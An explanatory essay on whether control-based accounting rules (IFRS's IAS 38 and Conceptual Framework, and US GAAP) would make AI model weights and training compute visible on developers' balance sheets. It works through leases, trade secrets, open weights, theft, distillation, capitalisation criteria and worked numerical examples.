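# Could accounting rules based on control make AI model weights and training compute visible on developers' balance sheets?

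## What makes something an asset in a company's accounts?

A balance sheet lists what a company has (its assets) and what it owes (its liabilities) on a single date. Assets minus liabilities give equity, the part that belongs to the shareholders. A separate income statement shows what the company earned and spent over a year. When a company spends money, its accountants must either capitalise or expense the spending. If they capitalise it, they record an asset and deduct its cost from profit gradually over the following years. If they expense it, they deduct the full amount from that year's profit and record no asset.

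An AI model is stored as a very large file of numbers, called weights. To train a model, the developer runs enormous amounts of text and other data through it on thousands of specialised chips, and an algorithm adjusts the weights a little after each batch. Once training ends, anyone with a copy of the file and enough hardware can run the model. Compute is the capacity that developers use to train and run models, measured in chips, operations per second or total operations. Developers of frontier models, the most capable of their day, buy some of their compute, rent some, and reserve a great deal more for years ahead. The AI writer Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, put Anthropic's compute commitments at roughly $800 billion.

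Outsiders who want to know how few organisations command this capacity can look in company accounts, which auditors check and many large companies must publish by law. Whether weights and compute appear in them depends on what the accounting rules count as an asset. International rules base this on control, and a company can control something without legally owning it.

### A right, a potential and control

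The International Accounting Standards Board (IASB) writes the standards known as IFRS, which most countries outside the United States use. It also maintains the Conceptual Framework, a set of general principles meant to keep those standards consistent. Paragraph 4.3 of the Framework defines an asset as a "present economic resource" that the company controls "as a result of past events". Under paragraph 4.4, an economic resource is a right with "the potential to produce economic benefits". Deciding whether something is an asset therefore involves checking whether there is a right, whether it has the potential to produce economic benefits, and whether the company controls it.

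For the IASB, a haulage firm that owns a lorry has as its asset the rights to use the lorry, sell it and pledge it against a loan, rather than the lorry itself. Accountants write "lorry" because it is shorter. Rights usually come from contracts or legislation, but a company can also obtain them by creating or acquiring know-how that is not in the public domain. Rights that everybody has do not normally count, so the public road outside the firm's depot is not its asset, even though the firm benefits from it.

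A right can have the potential to produce benefits even if those benefits are unlikely. The right only has to exist now and, in at least one circumstance, bring the company a benefit that others do not get. A lottery ticket would meet this test. Spending money is evidence that a company sought future benefits, but it does not prove that the company obtained an asset. A developer that spends $50 million on a training run and ends up with a useless model may have no asset to record. A company can also obtain an asset without spending anything, as when a government grants it a valuable right.

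Control ties the resource to a particular company. Under paragraph 4.20 a company controls a resource if it has the present ability to direct its use and obtain whatever benefits flow from it, which includes the ability to keep others from doing so. Directing the use can mean deploying the resource in the company's own business or letting somebody else deploy it in theirs. Obtaining the benefits does not mean that there will be any, only that they will come to this company if they come at all. Enforceable legal rights usually supply control, though secrecy can do it too, and the board's own example is unpatented know-how that a company is able to keep secret. Bearing the risk is only one indication among several. Physical possession is not enough either: goods that an agent looks after for a principal remain the principal's asset, however good the lock on the agent's warehouse. (AI researchers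 also talk about controlling a model, by which they mean keeping its behaviour within bounds. The accounting term has nothing to do with that.)

One company can control the use of an asset while another holds title to it, as in an ordinary lease. Suppose a bakery leases a delivery van worth €30,000 for four years, at €500 a month. The leasing company keeps title, but the bakery decides every morning where the van goes, keeps what the deliveries earn, and can refuse to give the van back early as long as it pays the rent. The bakery therefore controls the right to use the van for four years. It records a right-of-use asset, along with a liability for the rent it has promised. At 5 per cent interest, the 48 payments are worth about €21,700 today, which is roughly the amount the bakery records.

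It follows from paragraph 4.20 that if one party controls a resource, no other party controls it. This holds even though both companies have a stake in the van, because the rule applies to rights. The bakery controls the right to use the van for four years, while the leasing company controls the right to collect the rent and to have the van back afterwards. However, for a lease like this one, IFRS 16, the leasing standard, requires the leasing company to keep the whole van on its own balance sheet, so adding up the two companies' assets would count part of the van twice.

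If the bakery had instead paid a courier firm to deliver its bread in whichever van was free, it would have used up the service as it received it and had no asset to record. A contract for computing capacity can resemble either the van lease or the courier service, and IFRS 16 has its own test for distinguishing a lease from a service.

### Definition, recognition and amount

When something meets the definition of an asset, the company must still decide whether to recognise it on its balance sheet, and at what amount. People often treat these as one question, and so assume that a company doesn't have an asset if it is missing from the balance sheet.

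Recognising an item means including it, with a sum of money attached, in the totals of the balance sheet or the income statement. Many things that meet the definition of an asset are not recognised. Under the IFRS Foundation's text, recognition has to give readers relevant information and a faithful picture, at a cost that the benefits justify. Doubt about whether the asset exists counts against recognition, as does a low probability of any benefit or an amount that nobody can estimate with tolerable accuracy. The board singles out cases where the only method is to forecast cash flows and the range of outcomes is exceptionally wide, or where the forecaster has to work out one asset's share of the money that many assets earn together. Valuing a set of model weights by its future earnings would involve both difficulties. If the company recognises no asset, it records the money it spent as an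 expense.

The amount recorded for an asset depends on the measurement basis. Historical cost starts from what the company paid and goes down as the company uses the asset up or writes it off. Current-value measures use today's conditions, such as the price a buyer would pay, the cash the company expects to earn from the asset, or the cost of an equivalent one. If a developer buys chips for $100 million and depreciates them evenly over five years, their carrying amount, the figure in the balance sheet, is $60 million after two years. Second-hand chips of that kind might by then sell for $30 million or $90 million, but the historical cost figure stays at $60 million unless the company no longer expects to recover that much from them.

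A developer can reserve computing capacity without recording anything on its balance sheet. If it signs a contract for next year's capacity, and the supplier has not yet delivered anything and the developer has not yet paid anything, accountants call the agreement an executory contract. The IASB treats the right to receive the capacity and the duty to pay for it as one inseparable item, which is an asset if the terms are currently favourable and a liability if they are unfavourable. A company that measures at historical cost normally records nothing for such a contract, whatever its size, because neither side has delivered or paid anything.

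### Why the Framework does not settle the matter

A company cannot use paragraph 4.3 to override a standard, because the Framework is not itself a standard and overrides none of them. The Basis for Conclusions to the IFRS Foundation's *Conceptual Framework for Financial Reporting* (2022) explains that the board stated this explicitly to stop companies from setting aside standards they think contradict the Framework. Some commentators wanted to bind the board as well, so that it could never write a standard that departed from the Framework's concepts. The board refused because thinking and economic conditions change, and a new standard may have to reflect those changes before the Framework does. The 2018 revision of the Framework did not automatically change existing standards. It directly affected only companies that had to develop their own accounting policy, either because no standard covered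 their case or because a standard gave them a choice.

Model weights have no physical substance, so they fall under IAS 38, the standard on intangible assets, which has its own test for what qualifies. IAS 38 still defines an asset as the Framework did before 2018, as a resource that the company controls because of a past event and from which "future economic benefits are expected to flow" to the company.

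The IASB staff paper *Asset definition and supporting concepts* (2016) reviews the dispute over the word "expected" in the old definition of an asset. Some people took the word to set a minimum probability, so that something unlikely to produce benefits could never be an asset. Supporters of the new wording objected that this would exclude clear assets such as a purchased option, which gives its holder a real right even if it will probably expire unused. Opponents feared that companies would have to search for improbable assets and that more of these would end up on balance sheets. The staff replied that the board had for years read the old definition without a minimum probability, and that IAS 38 keeps improbable assets out through a recognition criterion rather than through the definition.

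If the staff were right, the outdated wording makes little difference to model weights, because both versions require control and a probability test applies at the recognition stage under either.

The wording may change. In May 2025 the IASB set out to make IAS 38 more suitable for newer types of intangible item. According to the IASB's *Intangible Assets* (2026), 12 of its 13 members agreed on 19 November 2026 to begin a targeted review of the recognition requirements and to work on better disclosure. Separate work on the definition of an intangible asset continues. The board has not yet decided whether it can make worthwhile changes to the standard without a longer project.

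### Four levels of visibility

How much an outsider can learn about weights or compute depends on where in the accounts a company puts them. There are four possibilities, shown here with an imaginary developer.

| Level | What a reader finds | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Recognised as a separate line | The balance sheet gives the item its own name and amount | "Computing equipment, $8 billion" |
| Recognised inside a larger total | The item counts towards a line that also holds other things | "Property and equipment, $15 billion", which takes in chips, buildings and office furniture |
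| Disclosed only in the notes | The notes describe the item, but no total includes it | A promise to buy $40 billion of computing capacity over six years |
| Absent | Neither the balance sheet nor the notes show the item | Weights whose training costs the company expensed in earlier years |

The table runs from most to least prominent, but a less prominent item can be more informative. Readers learn more about the developer's plans from the note about $40 billion of future capacity than from a $15 billion line that includes office furniture. A note can also split a total into its parts, which would show the chips separately. However, a recognised amount has to be consistent with the rest of the balance sheet, because assets minus liabilities must equal equity. This check doesn't apply to figures that appear only in notes. The IASB accepts that a company may have to use notes to give information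 about an asset it leaves off the balance sheet, and stresses that this information should be visible enough to make up for the omission.

Companies have some freedom in how they group items, but they show separately those that could influence the decisions of investors and lenders, the main readers of the accounts. IFRS 18, a new standard on presentation and disclosure, gives fuller guidance on grouping and applies from 1 January 2027 (IFRS Foundation, 2026).

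### Who reports under which rules

Most leading developers do not use IFRS. Alphabet (the parent of Google), Microsoft, Meta and Amazon follow US GAAP, the standards that the Financial Accounting Standards Board (FASB) sets for American companies. The same rules apply to Anthropic, because the US markets regulator requires domestic companies to report under US GAAP. Anthropic is a Delaware company, and its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 26 October, registers its shares for a Nasdaq listing.

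OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, filed for a stock-market listing on 8 June 2026, according to the data firm PitchBook (2026). Its audited figures for 2025 became public separately, when the journalist Ed Zitron reported revenue of $13.07 billion and costs of $34 billion and the Financial Times verified the figures, according to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*. Private American companies generally have no duty to publish accounts. If a developer doesn't publish them, all its assets are at the "absent" level for the public, whichever accounting rules it follows.

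Some developers outside the United States report under IFRS, including Tencent, the Chinese group behind the Hunyuan models. But Alibaba, the Chinese group that develops the Qwen models, uses US GAAP, so a developer's nationality doesn't reliably indicate which standards it follows. For the large American developers, the IFRS control test only indicates what they would record if they switched to IFRS.

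How hypothetical this is depends on how much the American definition of an asset differs from the international one. The FASB's *Conceptual Framework for Financial Reporting* (2021) defines an asset as "a present right of an entity to an economic benefit". The board deliberately left out the word "control" because it found that the word confused people, but it kept the idea that a company must be able to obtain the benefit and restrict others' access to it. Some people had taken "control" to mean the kind of control one company has over another. Others thought that a company had to control the eventual benefit. A shop, for example, controls its claim on a customer who owes it money, even though it can't control whether the customer pays.

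Most people who commented on the draft wanted the word "control" restored to the definition, as did Christine Botosan, the only one of the seven board members to vote against the chapter. She worried that people might apply the new definition to things like a public highway, which a company has a right to use but does not control. She also worried that two boards with the same intention could reach different answers because their wording differed.

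That danger looks small for weights and compute. Both boards accept that a company can benefit from secret know-how, and keep others from it, without legal protection. The FASB puts less weight on exclusivity and allows two companies to hold different rights in the same benefit, but it divides a lease much as the van example does, giving the lessee the use and the lessor the rent and residual value. Under the FASB's concepts, equipment that a company will acquire next year is not an asset today, although the contract to buy it might be. The FASB also concluded that its new wording did not change which items count as assets.

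Detailed rules override the FASB's concepts, as they do the IASB's. The FASB's concepts are not part of US GAAP, and an item that meets the definition of an asset must also satisfy other criteria before a company recognises it. Accounting Today's *FASB supplements conceptual framework with recognition and derecognition info* lists these as measurability and faithful representation. When US GAAP and IFRS treat the same weights or chips differently, the difference comes from their separate standards on research spending, leases and consolidation.

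## Does a developer control its model weights?

Suppose a developer has just trained a model. It keeps the only copies of the weights on its own servers, and customers can only send the model questions and pay for the answers. Under IFRS, whether the developer has an intangible asset depends on paragraphs 8 to 17 of the IASB's *International Accounting Standard 38 Intangible Assets*, which define one as "an identifiable non-monetary asset without physical substance". Meeting that definition is not enough for the developer to capitalise any cost.

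Model weights easily meet two parts of the definition. They are non-monetary, since they are neither money nor a claim to a fixed sum of money. They also count as lacking physical substance. Although they are stored on physical drives, under paragraph 4 accountants classify a mixed item by its more significant element, and the drives are worth very little compared with the weights. The remaining questions are whether the weights are identifiable, whether the developer controls them, and whether it can expect benefits from them.

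### Weights on the developer's own servers

An item is identifiable if it arises from legal rights, or if the company could separate it from the business and sell, license or rent it, even if it doesn't intend to. This requirement distinguishes such items from goodwill, the part of a business's value that can't be attributed to anything specific. Weights easily meet the requirement, because a developer can copy the file onto another company's machines. The recipient would also need software to run it, but under paragraph 12 an item can still be separable if the company would sell it together with a related asset.

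Under paragraph 17, benefits include cost savings as well as revenue, so a model that the developer uses only to write its own code can qualify. The expectation of benefits is easy to support for a model with paying customers. *CloakLM* (2026), a paper on protecting models from theft, points out that the trained model is the entire product for many providers. A model that did badly in testing and will never reach users might not meet the benefits requirement, even if the developer guards it well.

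Under paragraph 13 of IAS 38, a company controls an asset if it has the power to obtain the asset's benefits and "to restrict the access of others to those benefits". Customers who pay for a model's answers never receive the weights, so the developer keeps control when it sells access. The accounting firm Crowe reaches the same conclusion under US GAAP for most business AI services, in which the vendor keeps control of the model and the customer gets a service.

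Under paragraph 13 of IAS 38, as under the IASB's *Conceptual Framework*, a company can control an asset without enforceable legal rights, though control is then harder to demonstrate. The closest analogy to weights is the secret, unpatented know-how in paragraph 4.22 of the Framework. A developer must also keep its weights secret, because anyone who obtained them could use them too. Weights are easier to guard than a recipe in one respect, because no employee can memorize billions of numbers, but a single file transfer can copy them all.

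*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes how a developer can restrict access to its model weights. The developer can give staff access only while they need it, check identities with security keys, and have a dedicated team watch for unusual use. Even so, *AI Security Priorities* (2026) ranks securing weights against the most capable adversaries among the hardest problems in AI security.

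IAS 38 sets no minimum level of security. A jeweller controls its stock even though skilled thieves could steal it, and the same reasoning should apply to a developer whose defences would stop most intruders but perhaps not a foreign intelligence service. A developer that left its weights on an open server would have a much weaker case for claiming control.

### What the law protects

Copyright protects what people author, and no person writes a model's weights. For this reason, Sidley Austin lawyers writing in Chambers' *AI & Intellectual Property 2026* (2026), last updated in September, think US copyright in weights is unlikely. No US decision had squarely established such copyright by the middle of 2026. The lawyers also think a patent on the weights alone is unlikely, because US patent law doesn't cover bare numbers.

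British law leaves slightly more room for a copyright claim. When a computer generates a work without a human author, section 9(3) of the copyright statute treats whoever made the necessary arrangements as the author, as Chambers explains in a separate article. A developer could argue that its weights are such a work, but nobody has tested the argument, and the government has proposed removing the provision. The British chapter of Chambers' *AI & Intellectual Property 2026* calls copyright in weights doubtful and names secrecy as the main protection.

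In the European Union, some lawyers suggest that the database right could protect model weights. It covers substantial investment in obtaining, verifying or presenting the contents of a database, and lasts 15 years. Only people and companies based in the EU can hold it, so American developers could not use it. The EU's Court of Justice does not count investment in creating the contents, and training seems to create the weights. Wolters Kluwer's *Are AI models' weights protected databases?*, an undated blog post, argues that the weights already existed in some form in the training data and that training merely collects and organises them, but this is a stretch. The French law firm Dreyfus (2026) concludes that a trained model is not a database in the relevant sense.

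That leaves trade-secret law, which in the United States protects information that is valuable because others don't generally know it and can't readily find it out, provided its holder takes reasonable measures to keep it secret. The Sidley Austin lawyers list weights among the information that could qualify, and Dreyfus considers trade-secret law the most coherent tool for proprietary models. Courts face a growing number of these cases, according to *Protecting AI As a Trade Secret Can Create a 'Goldilocks' Problem* (Baake, 2026). The protection has no fixed term, but it doesn't stop a rival from developing the same thing independently or reverse engineering it.

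A developer's main legal right over its weights therefore lasts only as long as they stay secret, so legal rights and secrecy are not independent evidence of control. A patent owner, by contrast, can publish the invention and still exclude others. However, the encryption, tiered access and confidentiality terms that would persuade a court that a developer took reasonable measures to keep its weights secret should also help persuade an auditor that it can restrict access.

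Other people may have claims over the weights as well. In *Getty Images v Stability AI* (2025), the English High Court held that the weights of the image model Stable Diffusion did not store or reproduce Getty's pictures, and Getty has permission to appeal on that point. *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026) reports that the US Copyright Office disagrees and treats anything the weights contain as a fixed copy. If a court agreed with the Office and found a copyrighted work in the weights, making or downloading the model would infringe copyright. Under paragraph 4.13 of the Framework, it is uncertain whether an asset exists while the parties dispute whether the company has the right at all. But a claim for damages concerns what the developer may owe, so control of the weights would be in doubt only if the court might stop the developer from using them.

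### When other people have the weights

A developer that publishes its weights for anyone to download gives up the power to restrict access. According to the British chapter of Chambers, releasing open weights "generally destroys secrecy in the weights", though related know-how may stay protected. The developer can still run the model, but so can anyone else with the hardware. Under paragraph 4.9 of the Framework, know-how in the public domain, like a public road, is typically not a company's asset, so the developer has nothing to record for those weights from the day of release.

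A developer that publishes its weights may well profit from the release, for instance by renting out servers that run the model or by attracting engineers. Those benefits come from the servers and the developer's reputation. Paragraph 16 of IAS 38 normally keeps customer loyalty off the balance sheet, also for lack of control. If the developer used the model privately for three months before publishing it, it controlled the weights during that time. It also keeps control of any later version it doesn't publish.

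Many published models come with a restrictive licence. These licences usually let people download, run and modify the weights, but according to Cooley's *Unlocking the Weights* (2026), they can also limit commercial use, cap volume, and ban using the model to build a competing one. It is uncertain whom these restrictions bind. A copyright owner can act against anyone who copies the work, but a developer without copyright has to rely mainly on the contract, which normally binds only those who agreed to it. Someone who got the file from a third party may not have agreed to it. The Wolters Kluwer post recommends the database right partly because it would let European developers enforce licence conditions beyond contract law.

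The developer in this case probably does not control the weights as a whole, but it may control a narrower right to charge some of the companies that use them. Suppose the licence is free for companies with fewer than a million users, and larger ones must pay. If large companies do pay, the developer has a right to charge them that no competitor has, and the payments are evidence that the restriction works. Under paragraph 16 of IAS 38, purchases and sales of customer relationships can similarly be evidence of control, even without legal rights. If large companies could safely ignore the licence, the developer would be no better off than if it had attached no conditions.

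A thief who copies the weights doesn't remove the developer's own copy, so the developer can go on selling answers. Only its power to keep others from using the weights is in doubt. *CloakLM* warns that a competitor could reuse a stolen model, adapt it or sell access to it at negligible extra cost. Whether the developer keeps control depends largely on how widely the copy spreads. If a single thief keeps it secret, the weights remain generally unknown and the developer can sue. The developer probably still controls them, but it may have to write the asset down because it now expects to earn less. If no court can reach the thief, the right to sue is worth little, though the developer still excludes everyone else.

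A public leak is worse. *IP Protection in the Era of Visual Generative AI* (2026) notes that the holder may lose practical control over reuse after a leak or wide circulation. Respectable companies might still avoid using the weights for fear of a lawsuit, which would leave the developer some power to exclude others. If they stopped worrying, the developer would be in the same position as if it had published the weights deliberately.

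A developer that protects its weights mainly through secrecy has much less protection left once stolen copies are circulating, though it can be argued that a thief gets only a copy and the developer keeps the asset itself. The IASB's *Definition of intangible asset and supporting requirements (SaaS test case)* (2026), a July staff paper on software that suppliers run for their customers, gives this argument some support. The staff's initial view is that the underlying item in a licence is the intellectual property, not any copy of it, and that only one party can have the right to direct its use. But they developed this view for licensed software, where the supplier's copyright survives however many copies exist. They also concede that easy copying makes it hard to apply the control test to intellectual property in general.

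### Imitation and government restrictions

A competitor can imitate a model without obtaining its weights. In distillation, the competitor sends the model many questions and trains another model on the answers. Anthropic accused the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of doing this through roughly 24,000 fraudulent accounts and more than 16 million exchanges, according to the law firm Beck Reed Riden's May 2026 article *Understanding AI Distillation In The Trade Secret Context*. Sarah Tishler, a partner at the firm, told The New York Times in June that it is unclear whether distillation is illegal, according to the firm's *The New York Times Features Sarah Tishler's Analysis of Legal Gray Areas*.

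How much imitation weakens a developer's control depends on what the resource is. If it is the set of numbers that make up the weights, the developer still controls it, because the imitator has different numbers and the originals remain secret. The developer may still expect fewer benefits from the weights, since customers may leave for a cheaper imitation and the weights may lose their value sooner. If the resource is what the model can do, however, the developer no longer controls it. *IP Protection in the Era of Visual Generative AI* includes a model's capabilities and behaviour in the property that its owner wants to protect. Treating the resource as the numbers alone fits IAS 38 better, since a developer can sell or license a file of weights but can't stop others from building a model with the same abilities.

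Government restrictions can also affect control, depending on what they forbid. If the developer may not release or sell the model but can still use it internally, it keeps control because it can still exclude others and save money by using the model, though it expects less benefit. If the government forbids all use, the developer loses control because it no longer has the present ability to direct the use of the weights, even if it hopes the ban will end. A duty to test the model before release would not remove control, much as a haulage firm still controls a lorry that is subject to a speed limit.

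Licensing schemes are harder to judge. If an official must approve each customer, the developer still decides whom to propose and what to charge, so it probably keeps control. *AI Security Priorities* suggests that special hardware could hold the weights, which would let countries verify commitments about who may use a model. If the developer needed somebody else's consent to run its own model on that hardware, it would be hard to say that it alone directs the model's use.

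*Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) compares weights to object code, the machine-readable form of a program, to which a federal appeals court declined to extend free-speech protection. If the comparison holds, an American developer could not count on a free-speech challenge to overturn a restriction and restore its control.

### One model, a family or the whole system?

Accountants apply their rules to an item they call the unit of account, so a developer has to decide where one asset ends and the next begins. A training run leaves many checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved at particular moments. The developer may turn the last checkpoint into a family of models of different sizes, and it needs software to run them and to distribute customers' questions among its chips.

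The Framework gives reasons for treating rights as one unit, including that the company is unlikely to sell them separately and that they will not expire at different times. By these standards, a checkpoint is usually too small a unit, because nobody buys the intermediate ones. A family of models is often too large. If a developer publishes its smallest model and keeps two bigger ones secret, it controls only those two, so the question of control has no single answer for the family. The models may also go out of use years apart.

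The weights and the code are harder to separate. The Wolters Kluwer post describes a model as a very large file of weights and a small run file that sets out how to use them. Neither file does anything alone, but somebody else can write a different run file for the same architecture, so the weights can be transferred without the original code. The software that distributes questions usually serves several models and outlasts each of them. The most sensible unit is therefore probably one released model's weights and run file, with the serving software as a separate asset. The thousand copies on a developer's servers would count once if the board adopted the staff's view that the item is the intellectual property.

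Frequent updates make even this hard to apply. IASB staff report in *Potential changes to some aspects of the definition and recognition requirements* (2026) that companies that continuously revise software struggle to decide whether to write off old components and record new ones. Some accounting firms have also asked the board whether the asset is an AI application, the data behind it or both, according to the IASB's *Other potential test cases, including data resources and artificial intelligence-related data* (2026). The staff thought this question resembled those about other software and advised against a separate test case for AI.

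US GAAP and IFRS would normally agree on who controls secret weights, but they could diverge here. US GAAP has no rules specific to AI, and software that a company sells only as a hosted service typically falls under the rules for internal-use software, as the accounting firm EisnerAmper explains. The unit of account under those rules is the "software project". When the FASB revised the rules in September 2025, it chose not to define the term, because a definition might have changed practice or limited companies' judgement. One developer could therefore treat each model as a project, while another could treat a whole generation of models as one project.

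### Staff skill, and what "training" means

The researchers who build a model may be worth as much to the developer as the weights, but the developer normally cannot record them as an asset. Under paragraph 15 of IAS 38, a company usually has too little control over the benefits of a skilled team, because employees can leave and take their skill with them. The weights stay on the server when an engineer resigns. An engineer's knowledge of the developer's methods is an intermediate case. Under paragraph 14, a company can control the benefits of technical knowledge if its employees have a legal duty to keep it confidential, but that duty does not stop an engineer from using their skill at another company.

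Paragraph 69(b) of IAS 38 requires a company to expense spending on training activities, but the standard dates from 1998 and uses "training" to mean the training of people, not AI models. In 2020 the committee that answers questions about applying IFRS considered a company that had trained its employees to understand a customer's equipment. The committee concluded that the company had to expense the cost, even though its contract let it charge the customer for the training.

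A few people the IASB staff consulted asked whether the ban also covers training an AI application. The staff replied that the board could consider this in its wider review of recognition, and the board has not yet answered. The ban probably does not extend that far, because it rests on the company having no asset it can recognise when the skill belongs to employees who may leave. A successful AI training run produces a file that the developer can restrict access to.

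## How much of the cost of training would be recorded as an asset?

A developer that controls its weights still has to work out how much of its spending on them to record as an asset. ICAEW's *IAS 38 Intangible Assets*, a summary by the English accountants' institute, explains that under IFRS companies record most of the costs of creating their own intangible items as expenses rather than as assets, except for certain development costs.

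### Research, development and six criteria

The IASB's standard splits an internal project into a research phase and a development phase. In the research phase, people investigate something in the hope of gaining new scientific or technical knowledge. In the development phase, they apply that knowledge to a plan or design for a new or much better product, before anyone uses or sells it commercially. A company must expense all its research, because at that stage it can't show that it has an asset that will probably bring benefits. It must capitalise its development spending once it can demonstrate all six things in paragraph 57:

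1. It is technically feasible to complete the asset.
2. The company intends to complete it and then use or sell it.
3. The company is able to use or sell it.
4. The asset will probably bring benefits, for instance because its output has a market.
5. The company has the money, skills and other resources to finish.
6. The company can reliably measure what it spends on the asset during development.

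A large developer with paying customers should have little trouble meeting the second, third and fourth criteria. It can meet the fifth with a business plan or a lender's indication that it will fund the work. To measure the spending, it mostly needs to log which jobs ran on which chips and for how long. The remaining criterion, technical feasibility, is much harder to judge.

Capitalising is not optional under paragraph 57, but a company may be able to avoid it under paragraph 53. If the company can't distinguish a project's research phase from its development phase, it must treat the whole project as research. A frontier developer may be able to argue that the phases are inseparable, because the same people may run experiments and oversee the main training run on the same day, using the same cluster of chips.

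A company can record costs as part of an asset only from the day it first meets all the criteria, and under paragraph 71, it cannot later add spending that it has already expensed. In the standard's example, a company spends 1,000 currency units on a new production process in one year, 900 of them before it meets the criteria on 1 December. It records an asset of 100, and the other 900 never appear on the balance sheet, even if the process succeeds.

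From that day the company includes all costs directly attributable to creating the asset and getting it ready for use. For weights, these would include rented computing capacity, the pay of the engineers who work on the run, and part of the cost of any data licence. The company excludes general overheads and the cost of teaching staff to operate the asset.

### From the first experiments to the safety tests

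Before a developer commits to a big model, it trains many small ones to compare designs and data mixtures. Paragraph 56 lists the search for alternatives, their evaluation and their final selection as research activities, so the developer expenses these runs, including the one that produced the chosen design.

The treatment of a failed run depends on when it fails. If the developer hasn't yet met the criteria for capitalising costs, it has already expensed the money. After it starts to capitalise the final run, a hardware fault might corrupt the weights and force the engineers to go back to a copy from a week earlier. The lost week is probably an expense, because paragraph 67 excludes "identified inefficiencies" from the cost of an asset. If the developer abandons the model, it writes off everything it has capitalised.

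The final training run looks much more like development, which under paragraph 59 includes building and testing a chosen alternative. So does most post-training, the further training that turns a model that only continues text into one that follows instructions. *Capitalising AI tools under IAS 38*, a guide from the accounting firm PKF, lists refining models, preparing training data and fine-tuning for production among the activities that may count as development. Inventing a new post-training method would still be research.

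Only some of the cost of safety work can be included in the asset. A developer that tests a particular model before release, to find out whether it works as intended, is preparing that model for use and can include the cost. General research on why models deceive people is an expense, like any other research. Monitoring a model after release is also an expense because, under paragraph 30, a company can't add costs to an asset once it is in the condition management intended. For the same reason, a developer that holds back a finished model for two months for commercial reasons can't add the cost of those months. But if management won't release a model until it passes its safety tests, the model is arguably not yet in its intended condition, and the cost of the tests can still be included.

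### When is a model technically feasible?

A developer could argue that a model is feasible before the final run begins. Its engineers have measured how the error of small models falls as they add compute, and can extrapolate to the large model. They have also completed similar runs. The first criterion in paragraph 57 requires the company to show that it can finish the asset and use or sell it, which is easier than showing that the model will beat its competitors.

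But this argument relies on extrapolating the model's error at predicting text, which is a much weaker guide to whether the model will be able to repair a large program or follow a complicated contract. A more cautious view is that the developer can't show feasibility until it can test copies of the model saved partway through the run. The strictest view is that it has to wait until after post-training and the safety tests, since a model that fails those tests won't go on sale. Practice in other industries varies just as widely. Drug companies that use IFRS usually wait until a regulator approves a medicine before they capitalise its development costs, while carmakers capitalise much of the cost of designing a new car. PKF expects AI projects to have longer research phases than other intangible assets, because their success is less certain.

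For a developer that has already built several models in the same way, it seems most reasonable to start recording training costs as an asset at some point during the final run. This starting point would be harder to defend for a first model or one with a radically new design.

### A programme that costs $2,000 million

A hypothetical developer spends $2 billion on a model between January and June, with $1.2 billion going to exploratory work, $600 million to the final run and $200 million to post-training, including tests. It meets the criteria after spending the first $150 million of the final run. It therefore capitalises the remaining $450 million of the run and the $200 million of post-training, a total of $650 million, or about a third of what it spent.

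The model is ready on 1 July, and the developer expects to use it for 18 months. Amortisation spreads the $650 million evenly over that time, at about $36 million a month. By 31 December the developer has charged $217 million against profit, leaving a carrying amount of $433 million.

| | Capitalise what meets the criteria | Expense everything |
|---|---|---|
| Charged against profit in the first year | $1,567 million | $2,000 million |
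| Asset at the end of the first year | $433 million | None |
| Charged against profit in the second year | $433 million | None |
| Asset at the end of the second year | None | None |

The developer charges $2,000 million against profit over the two years whether or not it capitalises any of the cost. Capitalising only moves some of the charge to the second year and puts an asset on the balance sheet in the meantime.

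The amount capitalised depends heavily on when the developer judges the model to be feasible. If it makes that judgement at the start of the final run, it capitalises $800 million. If it waits until the end of that run, it capitalises $200 million, and if it waits for the last safety test, it capitalises almost nothing. Two honest developers with careful auditors could therefore report amounts at opposite ends of this range for identical models.

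The useful life matters almost as much. Amortisation starts when the model is available for use, even if no customer has it yet. PKF gives 3 to 10 years as typical for software but warns that AI tools may go out of date faster. If the $650 million were amortised over three years, $542 million would remain at the end of December, but nothing would remain if it were amortised over six months. New versions can arrive quickly. MiniMax's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) describes updates called M2 and M2.1 in the last quarter of 2025, and M2.5 the following February. But a developer may keep selling an old model after its successor appears, and paragraph 93 of IAS 38 doesn't let a company choose an unrealistically short life just to be prudent.

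If the weights lose value sooner than expected, the developer has to write them down. Suppose a rival releases a better and cheaper model in December, and the developer can now recover only $300 million from its own weights, whether by using or selling them. It writes the weights down from $433 million to $300 million and records an impairment loss of $133 million. In practice, a loss like this could go unrecorded. Weights earn money only together with servers and serving software, so the developer would normally test the whole group of assets at once, and strong earnings from a newer model in the group could offset an obsolete model's loss of value. If the model's prospects recover, IFRS allows the developer to reverse an impairment loss, up to the value at which it would have carried the weights without the loss. US GAAP doesn't allow this for assets that a company continues to use.

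### How spending on chips becomes part of the weights

Some of the $650 million may have first appeared on the balance sheet as equipment, in the form of the developer's own chips. A company normally records depreciation on its chips as an expense, but under paragraph 49 of IAS 16, the standard on property and equipment, it may include the depreciation of equipment used for development in the cost of an intangible asset.

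Suppose $300 million of the final run's $450 million cost is depreciation on the developer's own chips. The equipment line falls by $300 million and the weights line rises by the same amount, with no effect on profit until amortisation begins. At the end of December, $200 million of this remains in intangible assets. A developer that rents computing as a service records a similar amount for the weights, because IAS 38 also includes the cost of services used to create an asset. That developer pays from cash, and the amount never passes through the equipment line.

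The $200 million represents computing that the developer has already done and can't use to train another model. The equipment line would have fallen by the same $300 million if the developer had expensed the depreciation. Anyone who added the $200 million to the equipment line to measure compute would therefore be mixing past use with present capacity.

### Why the figure shows neither capability nor value

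The recorded cost of a model leaves out most of what made it good. In the example, the $1,200 million of exploratory work may have produced the ideas that distinguish the model from others. If the developer reuses those ideas, its next model may be more capable yet cost less to train, and it would then be recorded at a lower amount than its predecessor. A wasteful developer records a larger asset than an efficient one, unless it identifies and excludes the waste. Paying more for chips also raises the recorded amount without improving the model.

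Cost is also a poor guide to value. In the IASB's illustration, the know-how that the company records at 100 has a recoverable amount of 500. A year later the company has capitalised another 2,000, bringing the total to 2,100, but the recoverable amount is only 1,900, so it must write the asset down by 200. Under the standard, the company must lower the recorded figure when the recoverable amount falls below it, but can't raise the figure when the recoverable amount is higher.

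IAS 38 lets companies revalue some intangible assets, but a developer could hardly ever use this option for weights. It requires an active market with frequent trades and public prices, like those for taxi or fishing licences in some places. Paragraph 78 rules out such a market for patents and trademarks because each one is unique, and so are a frontier model's weights. Even with a market, the developer couldn't revalue a model whose costs it had expensed in full, because paragraph 76 excludes assets that the company never recognised.

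### American rules on the same spending

US GAAP has a simpler default, which is to expense development as well as research. Software is the main exception, and its rules depend on how customers get the product.

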